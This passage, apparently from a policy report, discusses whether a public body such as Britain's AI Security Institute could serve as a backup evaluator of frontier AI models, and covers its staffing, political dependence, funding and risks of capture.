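Giving a backup evaluator access is easier than finding experts to staff it. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluators and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people to work on the most capable models. If the public body in the example hired its staff from the smallest evaluator, that evaluator's capacity might fall from three reviews to one. Suspending the largest evaluator would then leave 5 + 4 + 1 + 2 = 12 reviews, the same number as without the public body. A fallback helps only if it brings new people into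 the field or lets existing ones do more.

A public body would also depend on politics. AISI cannot compel developers to share their models. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite Politico. Access returned after 17 days, but even a gap that short could use up all the time an evaluator has before a release. A government that wanted a dependable fallback would need a legal right of access and could not rely on another country's institute.

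The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's science department, so ministers could probably shrink it without changing any law. Its funding is growing, but a body that keeps staff in reserve is easy to cut when no evaluator has failed for several years. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. Fees would make the body less vulnerable to budget cuts, but developers could threaten to stop paying after a critical review unless the law required them to pay.

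Capture could also come from the evaluators. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British evaluation firms win business, and Britain's national accreditation service to certify them. AISI would then be embarrassed if one of those firms lost its certificate, and might argue for leniency. The body that takes over a suspended evaluator's work would also have a conflict of interest, so it should not decide whether to suspend the evaluator. It could be harsh to gain work if it had spare staff, or lenient to avoid work if it had none.
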